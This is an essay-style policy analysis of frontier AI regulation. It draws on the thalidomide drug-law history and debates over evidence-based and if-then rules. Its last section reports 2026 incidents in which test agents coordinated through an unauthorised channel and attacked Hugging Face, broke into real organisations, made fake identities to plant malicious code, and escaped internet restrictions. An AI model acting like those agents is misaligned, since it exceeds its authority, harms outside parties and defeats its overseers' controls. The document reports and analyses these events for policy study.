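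In September 1960, the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence of a drug's safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but could start selling it after 60 days if the agency didn't object. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, repeatedly found it incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Richardson-Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962.

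Congress was already considering new drug legislation. Senator Estes Kefauver had started hearings on the industry in 1959 and introduced a bill in April 1961. It would have required proof that drugs worked and, to lower prices, made companies license their patents to competitors after three years. By June 1962 his opponents had weakened the bill considerably. The Washington Post published Kelsey's story in July, and President Kennedy signed a new law on October 10.

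The law required companies to prove effectiveness through well-controlled studies, as Kefauver had wanted, and ended the rule that approved drugs automatically after 60 days. After the news about thalidomide, Congress also required consent from people in drug trials, with exceptions. Congress dropped the patent provisions.

This case only partly supports the claim that crises produce badly designed laws. Congress acted within three months of the newspaper story, but it used ideas from years of hearings, and American drug approval is still based on the law it passed. But the requirement to prove effectiveness addressed a different problem, since thalidomide worked as a sedative and the scandal was about its safety. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half with little benefit to patients. His critics replied that the decline had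 started before 1962 and also occurred in other countries.

The older law did more than the new one to limit the damage in the United States, because it gave Kelsey the power to refuse approval. It too was passed in response to a crisis, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people in 1937. Kelsey's case suggests that, for AI, giving an official the authority to delay a release may matter more than choosing the perfect test. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA some of that authority, but its provision for release after a missed deadline resembles the rule that Congress abolished in 1962.

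Requiring approval before sale also did not protect everyone. Richardson-Merrell had already distributed more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for what it called research, and the FDA later counted 17 affected American children. AI companies similarly use models internally and give them to selected partners before public release.

The comparison has limits, though. By 1962 the FDA had decades of experience, and researchers already knew how to run a controlled drug trial. AI has no agency with comparable experience, and its tests are much less settled. A developer also can't withdraw model weights that others have copied, whereas a manufacturer could stop selling thalidomide. A single case can't show how often laws passed after a crisis turn out well.

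### The case against early rules

Early rules can delay benefits that are more certain than the harms they prevent. Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives a month through better medicine, and delaying it three months for testing and repairs would halve the chance of a disaster that kills a million people. The model would have saved 3,000 lives in those months, so the delay is worthwhile only if the original chance of disaster exceeds 0.6%. Someone who puts that chance at 0.1% would release the model, while someone who puts it at 2% would wait. Neither could prove the other wrong with current evidence. Some experts find human extinction from AI plausible and others find it implausible, according to the second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026).

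Rules can also favour large companies. If an outside assessment costs $5 million, a developer with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, but one with $50 million spends 10%. The American state laws reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers from most duties. Critics suspect the motives of companies that ask for regulation. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto mentions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Amodei's September essay could be read as marketing for that listing, though he takes Amodei's worries at face value. A commercial motive is a reason to check carefully for provisions that exclude competitors, but it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

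Foreign competition is probably the most influential objection in Washington. Troy Meink, the secretary of the US Air Force, called AI a race the United States cannot lose, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*. His point applies more to limits on training than to a 30-day review before release. During the review, the developer can continue its research and the armed forces can use the model, so the country mostly loses a month of sales and civilian benefits. However, a rule that stopped training or internal use could reduce the country's lead over rivals that had no such rule.

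Early rules can also commit everybody to the wrong test. Mengesha and colleagues write that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the planners who prepared for one didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. AI tests can become outdated even faster, as AISI found when GPT-6.2 Astra solved its Zero Energy range. Amodei says similar worries led Anthropic to favour transparency laws in 2023 and 2024, because detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the most serious risks. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough to justify mandatory testing.

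Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands is fragile, because protection fails once one model escapes control. Better software security and stronger checks on suppliers of biological materials would help against any model, including one that a foreign company releases without testing, and don't depend on predicting which model will be dangerous.

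This argument strongly supports investing in defences, but not replacing testing with them. A hospital can't prepare well for an attack that nobody has described, and society might not recover from the worst disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support transparency requirements and research into AI risks. Fist and colleagues also combine resilience with more government visibility into AI companies. They look for measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never appear, and are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm.

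Mengesha and colleagues tried to identify such measures systematically. They listed scenarios, rated the abilities a government would need in each, and compared the rankings under several decision rules. The ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. They rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, so this ranking is very provisional. But the method lets a government prepare without first agreeing on how likely each disaster is.

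### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of risk before adopting highly committal rules. Governor Gavin Newsom similarly called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed California's SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also wanted governments to understand AI's marginal risks before departing from existing regulation.

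Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that some kinds of rule should come before the evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on releasing Alder would be substantive, while a duty to report how many times testers ran each task would be a process rule. A lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to adopt the reporting rule, which would produce that evidence.

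They proposed 15 such measures, including registering models, assessing risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part by February 2025, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. American states have since added several.

Part of their argument is that companies choose which evidence to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Outside researchers couldn't study the company's decisions because they didn't know about them. If governments regulate only on the evidence companies publish, they will tend to overlook problems that companies prefer not to disclose.

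Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaigns to delay regulation, and object that five of Bommasani's co-authors hadn't disclosed their ties to AI companies. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. Casper and colleagues also play down some burdens. Having to register a model is a small burden, but an independent assessment can take weeks and may delay a release as much as a substantive rule would.

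The two groups ended up closer than this exchange suggests. By July 2025, Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors were urging governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure by companies and protect outside researchers. They also warned that people had misused demands for evidence to justify inaction. Both groups now support rules that produce information, and they differ mainly in how much evidence they would require before a government restricts what developers can do. A sensible standard would depend on how heavy a burden the rule imposes, so a government would need much stronger evidence to ban a model than to require a report on it.

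### Conditional commitments

Conditional, or "if-then", commitments let people agree on a response before they agree on the danger. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a specified capability, the developer must delay it until specified protections are in place.

The person in his example has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no relevant expertise. The condition is met if a model gives such a person a substantial chance (say, more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that reliably keep determined users from getting that help, and store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it.

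Suppose that protections cost 20 units, a dangerous model without them causes 100 units of harm, and a test costs half a unit. One expert thinks there is a 50% chance that the next model will be dangerous, and another thinks there is a 1% chance. Ignoring false alarms, their expected costs are:

| Policy | Expert who says 50% | Expert who says 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Require protections now | 20 | 20 |
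| Do nothing | 50 | 1 |
| Test, and require protections if the model is dangerous | 10.5 | 0.7 |
| The same, with a test that misses 30% of dangerous models | 22.5 | 0.94 |

Both experts prefer the conditional policy when the test is perfect, but the worried expert would rather require protections immediately when only the weaker test is available. The compromise therefore depends on good testing, which gives even a sceptic who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation a reason to support better tests.

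A policy that takes effect only when a model meets a set condition imposes little burden beyond testing until then, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out. Most company frameworks already use this structure. But *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that their triggers are internal to each company and separate for each hazard, and that their clauses about rivals only loosen protections. Governments could instead require every developer to strengthen its protections once any developer's model crosses a shared threshold.

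The Carnegie Endowment paper accepts that voluntary commitments probably won't stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. It also warns that if-then commitments suit discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, and that tests may never fully rule out a dangerous ability. Karnofsky hoped that regulators could adopt commitments that had proved practical, possibly from about 2026. States now enforce parts of companies' frameworks, but American developers still have no common threshold.

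A conditional law could also shorten the delay between danger and response, because Congress would spend its two years legislating before the evidence arrived, and a regulator would apply the rule once a model met the condition. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a model that copies itself to rented computers. Even with a conditional law, officials would have to know in advance who would detect the model, which agency would take charge, and what legal power that agency would have to shut the computers down.

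### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to Prasad's *AI Is Advancing Fast, But Can Humans Still Control It?* *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*, in War on the Rocks, reports that some refused to take part in what one agent called "clearly infrastructure hacking". On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

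Agents also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs in AISI's own tests, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. One created fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and it shut down the runs within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers.

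In these cases, AI agents exceeded their authority and people then contained them. The incidents were serious but fell well short of a permanent loss of control. The year therefore provides some evidence of how companies and governments respond to a warning that isn't yet a disaster.

| Date | Measure or response | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | European Commission |
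| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | California |
| June 2 | Trump orders a voluntary testing process | Nobody |
| June | Amodei proposes mandatory tests and a power to block releases | Nobody, unless it becomes law |
| **July 11–13** | **OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face** | |
| August 18 | OpenAI says it paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks | OpenAI |
| August 31 | Anthropic says it halted outside cyber tests and paused some higher-risk training | Anthropic |
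| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower progress and promises embedded evaluators | Anthropic |
| September 13–14 | Trump rejects calls for guardrails | |
| September 18 | Representative Gottheimer announces a bill for mandatory government reviews | Nobody, unless it becomes law |
| By September 25 | OpenAI pauses other training and tool use for its most capable models | OpenAI |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the voluntary White House Accord | Nobody |

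The binding duties in force in the second half of 2026 came from laws that predated the July attack. The companies responded fastest, but they could also decide when to end their responses. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on August 28. On September 20, another of its agents got past internet restrictions, and the company announced a wider pause. The second incident suggests that the August fixes were incomplete, though it doesn't show that restarting the run caused it.

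The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" was also circulating by August. In it, employees of AI companies asked governments to pace AI development. Fist and colleagues' response to the letter deals mainly with AI automating AI research, so the July attack may not have prompted the letter.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his two reasons were the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its successors. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He would start with embedded evaluators, then ask companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He had already proposed mandatory tests in June, so the attack seems to have changed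 his mind mainly about how fast companies should advance.

Altman and Musk supported the Anthropic CEO's call for the AI industry to slow down. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers but would do nothing about an agent that escapes during a test. War on the Rocks warns that calls for pacing could become "performative restraint".

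President Trump responded to Amodei's essay the next day by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and a day later said that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. In November, Amodei (2026) followed his essay with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The commentator thezvi explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei considers these principles a minimum and opposes broad federal limits on state laws.

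Opponents of early regulation can point out that companies paused training within weeks without a new law, much faster than Congress could have acted. But the president still rejected binding controls after the incidents provided new evidence, which weakens the case for waiting until the evidence is stronger. MeriTalk reported that Gottheimer announced his bill for mandatory reviews only in September. Even if the bill had been law in July, a review before release wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack, because the agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.
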